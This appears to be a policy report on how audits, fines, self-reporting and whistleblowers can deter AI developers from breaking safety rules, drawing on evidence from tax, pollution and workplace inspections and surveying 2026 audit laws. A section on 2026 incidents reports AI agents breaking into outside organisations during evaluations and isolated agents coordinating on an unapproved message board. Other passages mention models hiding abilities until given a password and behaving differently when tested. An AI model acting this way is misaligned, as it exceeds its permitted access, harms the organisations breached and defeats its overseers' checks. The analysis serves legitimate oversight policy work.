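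Companies might instead overreact to recent news. Dilmé and Garrett suggest using convictions to test for this. Convictions must fall if companies only imagine that the risk has risen, because fewer of them offend and the true inspection rate hasn't changed, but if inspections really have become more likely, convictions can rise even though offending falls. During a six-month police crackdown in the Georgetown area, arrests and fines rose sharply while crime fell modestly, which fits a real increase in enforcement. Residents continued to believe the risk was higher for at least a month after the crackdown ended.

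In Lukyanov's model, a finding ends the only relationship, so nobody is left to learn from it. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, the convicted firm also disappears, but later firms remember the case. There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so a public finding against one would probably attract close attention from the rest. They might learn less if the violation came to light through a leak, because a leak would show little about what auditors can find.

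### When a regulator should publish its capacity

In the opening example, developers expect detection with probability 0.48 if they know the auditor is strong and 0.08 if they know it is weak. If the auditor's capacity is secret, they expect detection with probability 0.36, and all of them comply in the first year. If it is public, they violate in the 30% of cases where the auditor is weak. Secrecy therefore improves compliance at first, but by the third year there is a 36% chance that a developer has seen two missed audits in a row and started to violate, compared with a 30% chance of violation if the auditor's capacity had been public all along.

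Secrecy is worse than publishing from the start when developers already have a low opinion of auditors. If they think that 60% of auditors are weak, they expect detection with probability 0.24 and violate even when the auditor is strong. Publishing the auditor's capacity would secure compliance in the 40% of cases where the auditor is strong. A strong auditor that developers doubt should therefore publish credible evidence of its capacity. Once strong auditors publish, a weak one gains little from withholding its capacity, because developers will infer that it is weak.

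What the regulator publishes affects how often firms offend. Dilmé and Garrett compare a regulator that publishes only its convictions with one that must also disclose whether it inspected in the previous period. They find that full disclosure raises average offending when inspections can be frequent enough. When inspections must be less frequent, disclosure can raise or lower offending. Under full disclosure, firms know when the regulator is idle, and offending then has to become common before the regulator finds it worthwhile to resume inspections.

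To illustrate their formulas, suppose a conviction is worth 20 to the regulator, an inspection costs 2, and starting up after a period without inspections costs a further 5. If the regulator values the next period at 95% of the current one and only convictions are public, the offending rate never exceeds about 15%. With full disclosure, the rate is 10% after a period with an inspection and 35% after a period without one. If a one-in-four chance of inspection is needed to deter firms, the regulator under full disclosure is idle about three-quarters of the time, and the average offending rate is about 29%.

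A regulator can reveal its capacity without naming the developers it is currently examining. It could publish the total number of audits it completed each year, including those that found no violations. Lukyanov notes that a record of all audits contains information that a list of findings leaves out. With 20 developers, a strong auditor in the opening example would complete about 12 audits a year and a weak one about two. If the published totals were around 12, a developer that had gone two years without an audit could see that the auditor was strong and that the developer had been lucky. Totals would show much less about accuracy, since an auditor could complete many audits by reading only developers' own reports. To demonstrate accuracy, the regulator could plant known violations in a sample of test records, with a developer's agreement, and publish the share that its auditors found.

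## What inspections in tax, pollution and workplace safety have shown

Nobody has yet measured how AI developers respond to stronger or weaker audits. But tax agencies, pollution regulators and workplace inspectors have checked on people and companies for decades, and some have let researchers study inspections assigned at random. Researchers can use the results to test whether better detection improves compliance among people who may never have estimated their chance of being caught.

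Researchers in these fields, like regulators, can't see hidden violations in official records. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), a testimony to the US Congress, gives an example. In the late 1980s the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled, because these plants had started to record injuries they used to leave out.

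Comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones can also mislead. Inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries. Injury rates usually fall after a sudden spike even without an inspection, which can make a useless visit look effective. The most convincing studies avoid these problems by using inspections assigned by lottery and measures of conduct that the inspected party does not control.

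### Tax evasion in Denmark

The clearest evidence that detection matters comes from an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, described in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011). The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen members of both groups.

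In a Danish experiment, tax audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that self-reported income made up about 5% of all income but 87% of the evasion that auditors detected. By those figures, detected evasion per krone was more than 100 times as high for self-reported income as for other income.

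The tax authority can check the wages on every return against the employer's report, so anyone who understates their wages is almost certain to be caught. Someone who leaves out cash earnings will probably be caught only if an auditor visits, and perhaps not even then. Auditors must have missed some unrecorded income, so the true difference in underreporting between wages and cash earnings is probably larger than the one they measured.

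This comparison alone can't prove that detection made the difference, because people who run their own businesses differ from employees in many ways. The randomized parts of the experiment are better evidence. Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters significantly affected self-reported income in the following year, and neither affected income reported by third parties, where there was little evasion left to deter. Some of the audits' effect could have come from people learning rules they had misunderstood. People learn much less from a letter that only threatens an audit, so the letters' effect is hard to explain except by the higher chance of detection.

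Kleven and colleagues concluded that Danes evade little tax mainly because third-party reports make evasion difficult, and less because they are reluctant to cheat. This finding fits the deterrence threshold well. But it comes from individuals filing yearly tax returns, for which an auditor can often establish the right answer.

### Random inspections of workplaces

Companies have more people and more complicated motives than individual taxpayers. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. All were single-site firms, and each inspected firm was matched with the uninspected firm closest to it in size in the same industry and region.

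Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards than the comparison group, and the cost of their injuries was 26% lower. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. The researchers used workers' compensation claims because an inspection gives a firm no new reason to record those differently. They found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, and 4.4% of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6% of the comparison group.

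The same three researchers later studied a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which workplaces to inspect from those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study, reports a smaller effect in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

| | California | Federal programme |
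|---|---|---|
| Years of inspections | 1996–2006 | 2001–2010 |
| Workplaces in the study | 818 | 13,251 |
| Injuries counted | Workers' compensation claims | Injuries causing days away from work |
| Estimated reduction | 9.4% | 3% |
| Statistically significant at 5% | Yes | No (p = 0.07) |

The 3% reduction is the average effect of being chosen by the lottery, but inspectors visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces. Among those visited, the reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection over about four years. At roughly $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent about $4,250 for each serious injury avoided. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because inspectors also visited 24% of the comparison workplaces within the next three years. If the injury figures came from employers' own records, better record-keeping after an inspection could also have hidden some of the improvement.

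An inspection therefore seems likely to make a workplace safer, though perhaps by only a few per cent. The larger California figure comes from one state and a much smaller sample, so it is a less reliable guide to the effect of inspections elsewhere.

Neither trial shows how many violations went undetected. A firm might have fewer injuries because it repaired a machine the inspector had cited, because the inspector gave useful advice, or because managers started paying more attention to safety. Levine also noted that the California study does not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. Since firms in both groups knew that an inspector might come, comparing them shows the effect of receiving a visit but not how they would all have responded if Cal/OSHA had visited twice as often or trained its inspectors to notice more.

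### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

In an experiment that ran alongside the auditor reform, Gujarat's pollution regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly.

In their 2014 working paper, Duflo and colleagues found that the experiment improved the usual measures of an agency's work. Inspectors were more than twice as likely to visit plants in the treatment group and more than twice as likely to cite them for violations. But they were no more likely to find extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted five times the legal limit.

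The way the regulator used its ordinary inspections probably explains this. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. The extra inspections were assigned at random, so most went to plants the regulator had seen little reason to visit. The regulator also reserved most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues calculated that an average inspection in the treatment group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group. A moderate polluter lost very little from a second citation without a serious penalty. In terms of the deterrence threshold, the extra inspections raised the probability of detection, but the sanction was so small for most of these plants that their expected loss hardly changed.

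Duflo and colleagues estimated how much the choice of plants mattered by fitting a model of the regulator's and plants' decisions to the experiment. In the model's simulations, inspections of plants chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of inspections assigned at random. Taken at face value, this means that doubling inspections by adding random ones would increase their total effect by only about a third. The small rise in compliance comes directly from the random comparison, but the factor of three also depends on the model's assumptions, so it deserves less confidence.

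These results are evidence against purely random audits, which companies can't predict but which take up much of an inspector's time where there is little to find. They don't show that a regulator can always do better by following its own judgement. Duflo and colleagues found that even in Gujarat, where inspectors could see and measure smoke, the regulator had poor information about which plants polluted most, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The auditor experiment also supports this view, since it reduced pollution without relying on more government inspections.

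### Cleaner air on monitored days

A predictable inspection can be accurate but misleading about what a company or city does the rest of the time. The United States has more than 1,200 sites that monitor fine particles in the air, and many measure only once every six days to save money. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates a year in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) compared the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days, using 13 years of satellite data that nobody on the ground could influence.

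Satellite measurements showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was over 7% when a county's recent pollution was near the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. It disappeared when a monitor went out of use, and Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day.

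These checks make weather or coincidence an unlikely explanation. Almost nothing else in a county changes on a six-day cycle, so the study gives strong evidence that people reduced pollution because of the monitoring schedule, but weaker evidence about who did so. The EPA penalises counties, not individual factories, for exceeding the limit, and Zou found that city governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public air quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less. The counties with the largest gaps also tended to have many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and so can probably reschedule their work quite easily.

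Nobody in this case had to break a rule on any particular day, and the air really was cleaner on monitored days, but the measurements still gave the EPA too low an estimate of average pollution. If pollution is 7% lower on the one day in six that is monitored, the official average is about 6% below the true average. A county with a true average of 15.9 micrograms per cubic metre would then appear to meet a limit of 15. This calculation assumes that the gap lasts all year, whereas Zou found the large gaps only at critical times.

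Monitoring every day would remove the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days, but at EPA prices it would cost about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000. Random dates would also make the schedule harder to exploit, though the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random dates are more expensive to administer.

A local government that runs its own pollution monitors can switch them off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors in the United States were more likely to stop working on days when local authorities had forecast bad air. They examined over 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is indirect evidence of deliberate shutdowns, since heavy pollution or the weather that traps it might also affect equipment. Still, a regulator can learn from missing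 records by checking whether they go missing when the company or city has most to hide.

Having an outside firm run the monitors may not solve the problem. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds that in Chinese cities where private firms run the monitoring stations, air pollution drops clearly around the time a city signs other contracts with the firm assigned to its stations. The firms' assignments were unrelated to the cities' earlier economic and environmental characteristics, so cleaner cities probably did not attract particular firms.

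Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect a laboratory emissions test, so unannounced or more frequent tests of the same kind would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

### Taxpayers who reported less after a warning

In 1995 Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers, telling them that it would closely examine their upcoming tax returns. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, compared them with taxpayers who received no letter. Low- and middle-income taxpayers who received the letter paid more tax, relative to the year before, than those who did not. The effect was much stronger among those who had farming or self-employment income or paid estimated tax, and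 who therefore had more opportunity to evade. Among the others it was not statistically significant, which is consistent with the Danish results.

When high-income taxpayers received the letter, by contrast, their reported income fell sharply compared with that of similar taxpayers who had received no letter. *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, 1998) suggests that this group treats an audit as a negotiation, with the tax return as the opening offer.

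A warning could then backfire. Suppose a taxpayer owes $100,000. An auditor will recover half of any tax she leaves out, with no penalty, and the audit will cost her $15,000 in advisers' fees. Without a letter, she expects the state to audit a return showing $60,000 but not one showing $90,000. Reporting $60,000 would cost her $95,000 in tax and fees, so she reports $90,000. With a letter, she expects an audit whatever she reports. Reporting $90,000 would now cost her $110,000, while reporting $60,000 would still cost $95,000. She therefore reports $60,000, and the state collects $80,000 instead of $90,000.

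The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the warning backfires because the audit is both certain and weak. The taxpayer learns from the letter that an auditor will come, but the letter doesn't help the auditor find the missing $40,000 or add a penalty for hiding it. If the auditor recovered everything, or if a penalty doubled the cost of what the auditor found, the taxpayer would gain nothing by reporting the lower figure.

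Because the state chose the recipients at random, the comparison is a fair test of the letters' effect. It is less clear that wealthy taxpayers evaded more tax. Some may have responded to the warning by hiring better advisers, who found legal ways to reduce the bill. High incomes also vary greatly from year to year, so a few unusual returns can move the average for a small group. The much larger Danish experiment found that threatening letters raised revenue overall, although that increase could hide a fall among the richest.

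Audits may also backfire by changing how people behave afterward. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovered. Participants complied more after effective audits and less after ineffective ones, and those who had been relatively honest reacted most strongly. This roughly fits the theory that violators learn from an audit that misses something. Because participants played for small sums in a laboratory, the experiment is better evidence about how people learn than about how much companies would change.

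Companies may also treat an audit as a sign that another is unlikely to come soon. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that American corporations gradually became more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. The researchers interpret this as companies revising their estimates of the risk of another audit. However, the tax authority does not choose companies at random, so changes in a company's business could have influenced both whether it was audited and how aggressively it reduced its tax afterwards. Aggressive tax planning can also be legal, so it is not a direct measure of rule-breaking.

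*The backfiring effect of auditing on tax compliance* (Mendoza, Wielhouwer and Kirchler, 2017) makes the broadest claim. It compared countries and found a U-shaped relationship, in which evasion is lower in countries with more auditing up to a point and higher again beyond it. This is the weakest causal evidence of the group. Governments with serious evasion problems have good reason to audit heavily, which would produce the rising part of the curve even if every audit improved compliance. Countries also differ in their tax rates, courts and trust in government, and none can observe hidden evasion directly.

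None of these studies shows that weak inspections led companies to abandon rules they had followed out of conscience, a risk the day-care study suggests. That may still happen, but on present evidence regulators have more reason to worry that a weak audit will achieve nothing, or that violators will learn from it how little an auditor can find.

### What carries over to AI developers

The Danish result is probably the most useful one for AI regulation. People reported their income accurately when someone who did not stand to gain from a false report had sent the tax authority the same figure. An AI developer's account of its own risk test is like income that only the taxpayer reports. If a separate cloud company supplied the computing power, its records could show that a test that should have run for three weeks had used only four days' worth. The records would not show whether the engineers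 asked the right questions, and a developer with its own data centre would have no outside supplier to contradict it.

The monitoring studies also apply fairly directly. AI developers can plan around a known audit date at least as easily as a county can, and a model that behaves differently when it detects a test poses the same problem as a Volkswagen engine. Auditors can respond with unannounced dates and varied tests. But they have no instrument that records how developers use their models internally, as Zou's satellite measured the air everywhere whether or not a monitor was running.

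The size of the effects is much harder to transfer to AI developers. The federal workplace study covered 13,251 workplaces and its result still fell just short of statistical significance, whereas only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. Suppose a regulator randomly chose three of six developers for strict audits, and afterwards only those three complied. If exactly three of the six would have complied regardless of the audits, this result would still arise by chance one time in 20.

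A regulator could get more observations by randomly choosing which practices to audit at each developer. With 20 practices at each of six developers, it would have 120 to compare instead of six. But the same managers oversee many of those practices, and if one audit made them more careful about everything, the unaudited practices would improve too. The comparison would then underestimate the effect of auditing or miss it.

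Injuries were common enough for the workplace studies to detect a difference of a few per cent. Serious harm from AI models may be far rarer. If one model in a hundred caused harm and audits reduced that risk by 9.4%, as inspections did for injuries in California, a trial would need about 170,000 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Waiting for harm to occur would also be unacceptable if a single case could be catastrophic.

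Researchers would therefore have to measure compliance itself, which is also easier in the older industries. A particle limit or a wage means roughly the same thing from one year to the next, so an auditor can compare this year's conduct with last year's. With AI, the required tests change as models change, and experts may disagree about whether a particular test was adequate. A rise in compliance could mean that developers had become more careful, or that the regulator had replaced a difficult test with an easier one. To distinguish between these explanations, auditors would need to keep at least some requirements and grading rules fixed for several years, even after better ones became available.

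## What auditors of AI developers can see and punish in 2026

To prove that a developer cut a risk test short, an auditor usually needs evidence from inside the company. Audits deter developers only if getting caught costs more than the shortcut saved. As of December 2026, the European Commission can demand access to AI models and impose very large fines, but it decides how often to look. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but its fine for a first violation cannot exceed $1 million, a tenth of what the developer in the earlier example saves by shortening one test.

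### Outputs, model internals and company records

With black-box access, the most limited kind, an auditor can send questions to a model and read its answers, much as a customer would. These tests can show that a model will help write malicious code or that a safety filter doesn't work, but not whether the developer checked for these problems before its own staff started using the model.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and retrain the model slightly to see how its behavior changes. This may help with a model that hides its abilities until it receives a password, because retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of these internals. Even the full set of weights, however, doesn't show whether the developer ended a three-week test after four days.

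That record, if it exists, is in the company's files. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts a developer's information into structural (safety policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and descriptions of controls), operational (staff interviews, incident records and test results) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). In the shortened test, the policy prescribes three weeks and the report confirms that a test took place, so an auditor who sees only those two documents finds nothing wrong. The logs or an engineer who was there could reveal the missing days. But developers are least willing to share logs and code, because a leak could expose trade secrets or help someone steal the model.

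Outside checks have concentrated on models, where a skipped safety practice leaves the least evidence. Gomez and colleagues describe a market at the end of 2025 in which specialist organisations tested models for dangerous abilities and other firms certified companies' information security. They found little evidence that outsiders checked whether developers complied with their own safety frameworks, and the checks largely excluded the risks of using a model internally before release. Conclusions about a model also go out of date faster than conclusions about how a company makes decisions, because the model and the methods for getting past its safeguards keep changing.

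### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rise as the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the audit could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Model outputs, a few internal documents and statements by staff, over weeks or a few months | Obvious dangerous abilities, broken safeguards, glaring gaps in the paperwork | Practice that differs from the paperwork, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
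| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of test logs, computing and decision records, and interviews, over several months | Carelessness, cherry-picked results, departures from policy in the areas sampled | Problems in areas not sampled, secret training, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Every model, detailed logs and safety decisions as they happen, over several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting, large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
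| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

A level 1 auditor would notice if the report on the risk test were missing, but not if the report described a longer test than the one the engineers ran. A level 2 auditor could compare the report with the test's log, or with records of how much computing power the test used. A level 3 auditor would already be following events when managers let staff start using the model. Level 4 is needed if the developer forges its logs so well that the monitoring system doesn't detect it.

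Level 2 audits depend heavily on sampling. Suppose a developer runs 20 required tests a year and shortens one. The auditor visits every year, examines five tests at random and recognises a shortened one 80% of the time. The detection probability is 5/20 × 0.8, or 0.2, which is below the earlier example's threshold of 0.25. Examining seven tests would raise it to 0.28. Even if a law requires an annual audit of every developer, the audit rate for a particular practice can therefore be below 1.

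In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, but stressed that these figures were very uncertain. They considered level 1 audits already feasible and expected level 2 audits to be feasible by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. With heavy investment, level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but these dates were also uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

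Level 2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditor. The best audits practical in 2026 could therefore deter a developer from being careless, or from cutting corners in ways that show up in its own records, but would do much less to deter one willing to falsify those records. Nobody has yet measured the detection accuracy of any of the four levels, so the threshold calculation still relies on an assumed figure.

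### Incidents that developers discovered late

Some of the most serious events of 2026 came to light without an audit. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. This led experts to question OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage date the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

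The agents had left a great deal of evidence. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. But the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew of its own involvement.

Anthropic's case took longer to become public. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

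OpenAI agents also got into an Australian government health website. On 10 November the Australian government published the recommendations from a review of the incident. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's account, says the government called the incident unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure of it inadequate.

These cases are good evidence that unauthorised actions can go unnoticed or undisclosed for a week to several months, even though developers have better access to their own systems than any auditor does. The cases do not by themselves prove that either company broke a required practice. That depends on what precautions the rules required and whether the company took them.

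A hidden violation would probably take longer to discover than these attacks did. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its systems, but a shortened risk test has no victim who might notice it.

### When developers report themselves

A regulator can also ask violators to come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that offering them a lower fine does not weaken deterrence, as long as that fine equals the expected fine for staying silent.

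If the probability of detection is 0.25 and the sanction is $40 million, a developer that breaks a rule and keeps quiet expects to lose $10 million. If the regulator charges $10 million to anyone who confesses before an audit, the developer does equally well either way, and a slightly lower charge gives it a reason to confess. This offer hardly changes a developer's decision about whether to break the rule, because it still expects to lose about $10 million if it does. But the regulator learns of the violation and can use its audits on developers that have not confessed.

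The scheme looks attractive for a regulator with weak detection. If the probability of detection is 0.1, a developer that stays silent loses $4 million on average, so it would confess if confessing cost slightly less than that in total. That is too little to deter a violation worth $10 million, but the regulator would learn about violations it would otherwise miss 90% of the time.

However, the $4 million has to cover everything the developer loses by confessing, not just the fine. If the regulator responds by ordering the full three-week test, the developer loses the $10 million it had saved, so it does better to stay silent even if the regulator waives the fine. A regulator that rarely finds violations can therefore get confessions only by letting violators keep most of what they gained, which may be acceptable for a late form but defeats the purpose of a rule about dangerous models.

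American states rely on compulsory incident reports instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. An incident rule therefore works properly only alongside a duty to monitor, which an auditor can check.

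The Illinois definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers certain events that cause death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single event. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If a model broke into another company's systems, injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage, the break-in might not count unless the model had also deceived its own developer. Shortening a test is not an incident under this definition, although it may violate other parts of the law.

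### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation long before a regulator does. Suppose audits find a shortened test with probability 0.1, and there is a separate probability w that an employee reports it and the regulator can confirm the report. If the two are independent, the overall detection probability is

1 − (1 − 0.1) × (1 − w).

This reaches the threshold of 0.25 when w is about 0.17. A one-in-six chance that somebody speaks up would therefore deter violations as much as raising the audits' own detection probability from 0.1 to 0.25, and would probably cost far less.

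*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines who becomes a whistleblower and what happens to them. It covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases come from 15 industries, and the most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations.

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
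| Had a moral motive, often among others | At least 87% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went to someone outside it. Many had doubted that anyone would act on their reports. Some figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

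The sample includes only well-known people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out those who stayed silent or whom nobody believed, so the study cannot estimate w. Beri and Baker think the low figure for anonymity partly reflects the sample, because anonymous sources are less likely to become famous. The low figure for financial motives may also be misleading, since only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

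Whistleblowers can also be slow. In cases of continuing wrongdoing with a known end date, the wrongdoing had lasted a median of three years. Delay weakens deterrence even if discovery is certain. If a $40 million sanction arrives three years after the violation and the developer discounts future losses by 10% a year, the sanction is equivalent to a loss of only about $30 million at the time of the decision, and the deterrence threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

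Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, letting them report anonymously, having enough staff to handle reports, and rewarding whistleblowers with a share of the sanction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects. Such a scheme also requires a lot of sorting. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people.

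Illinois has adopted the protections but not the reward. Its law prohibits retaliation against employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates on what the company has done. An engineer on another team who noticed the shortened test would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A reward of 30% of a $1 million fine would be only $300,000, which may not persuade someone to risk a career at a leading AI company, whereas 10% of a $900 million European fine would be $90 million.

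### Who may inspect and fine AI developers

By December 2026 several governments had rules that touch on audits of the most advanced developers.

| Rule | Who checks | Access | Maximum fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines since 2 August 2026 |
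| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor hired by the developer | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | In force 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State officials, with no compulsory outside audit | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
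| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Independent organisations, if the developer wants an assessment | Whatever the developer agrees to | None for declining | SB 813 on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | External auditor | No legal right to any | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission the widest powers. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If the documents are not enough to establish compliance, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's ordinary interface or request the source code. Refusing access or supplying misleading information can itself lead to a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on sale before August 2025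 into compliance.

The Act does not say how often the Commission must use these powers, so the Commission is like the regulator in the inspection game, who audits only when an audit seems worth the cost. Many leading developers have signed a code of practice that requires them to make someone responsible for checking how they manage serious risks and reporting the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code does not specify whether an employee or an outsider does the checking.

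Illinois takes the opposite approach, with a fixed audit rate and a low fine. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require an annual independent audit. The audit requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

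The Illinois audit checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed a safety framework. The framework must cover extensive internal use as well as public release, so a shortened test before internal use could fall within the audit. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The law does not provide for anyone to repeat a sample of the audits.

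Several details could limit what an Illinois audit reveals. The auditor has to say whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe material deviations, so the report can omit small ones. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or remove them from its offices, which protects secrets but makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The state receives a copy of the report that the developer has redacted.

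Neither California nor New York imposes a comparable duty, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Since January 2026, California's main AI safety law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking this law.

The two newer Californian laws set rules for AI auditors but don't require anyone to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework under which a state agency sets requirements for the expertise, methods and independence of verification organisations. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and prohibits anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit,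 according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Registration may keep out incompetent auditors, but the developers with the most to hide can decline an assessment, which makes their audit rate zero.

New York relies on officials to oversee AI developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will administer the act. Large developers must register with the office and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, currently every quarter. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* adds that a new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help the office review companies' safety frameworks. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

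The federal government does not require audits of AI developers. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) reports that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Tam's *United States*, a November survey of American rules, notes that several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, but none has become law. If one became law with requirements at least as strict as those of Illinois, the state could let developers comply with the federal rules instead of its own.

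Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for compulsory safety protections, including independent evaluation of models, rapid incident reports and a new regulator, but it has not set a date or the size of the penalties. On 18 November California published recommendations for further laws. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that these laws would include safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

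### What the fines can deter

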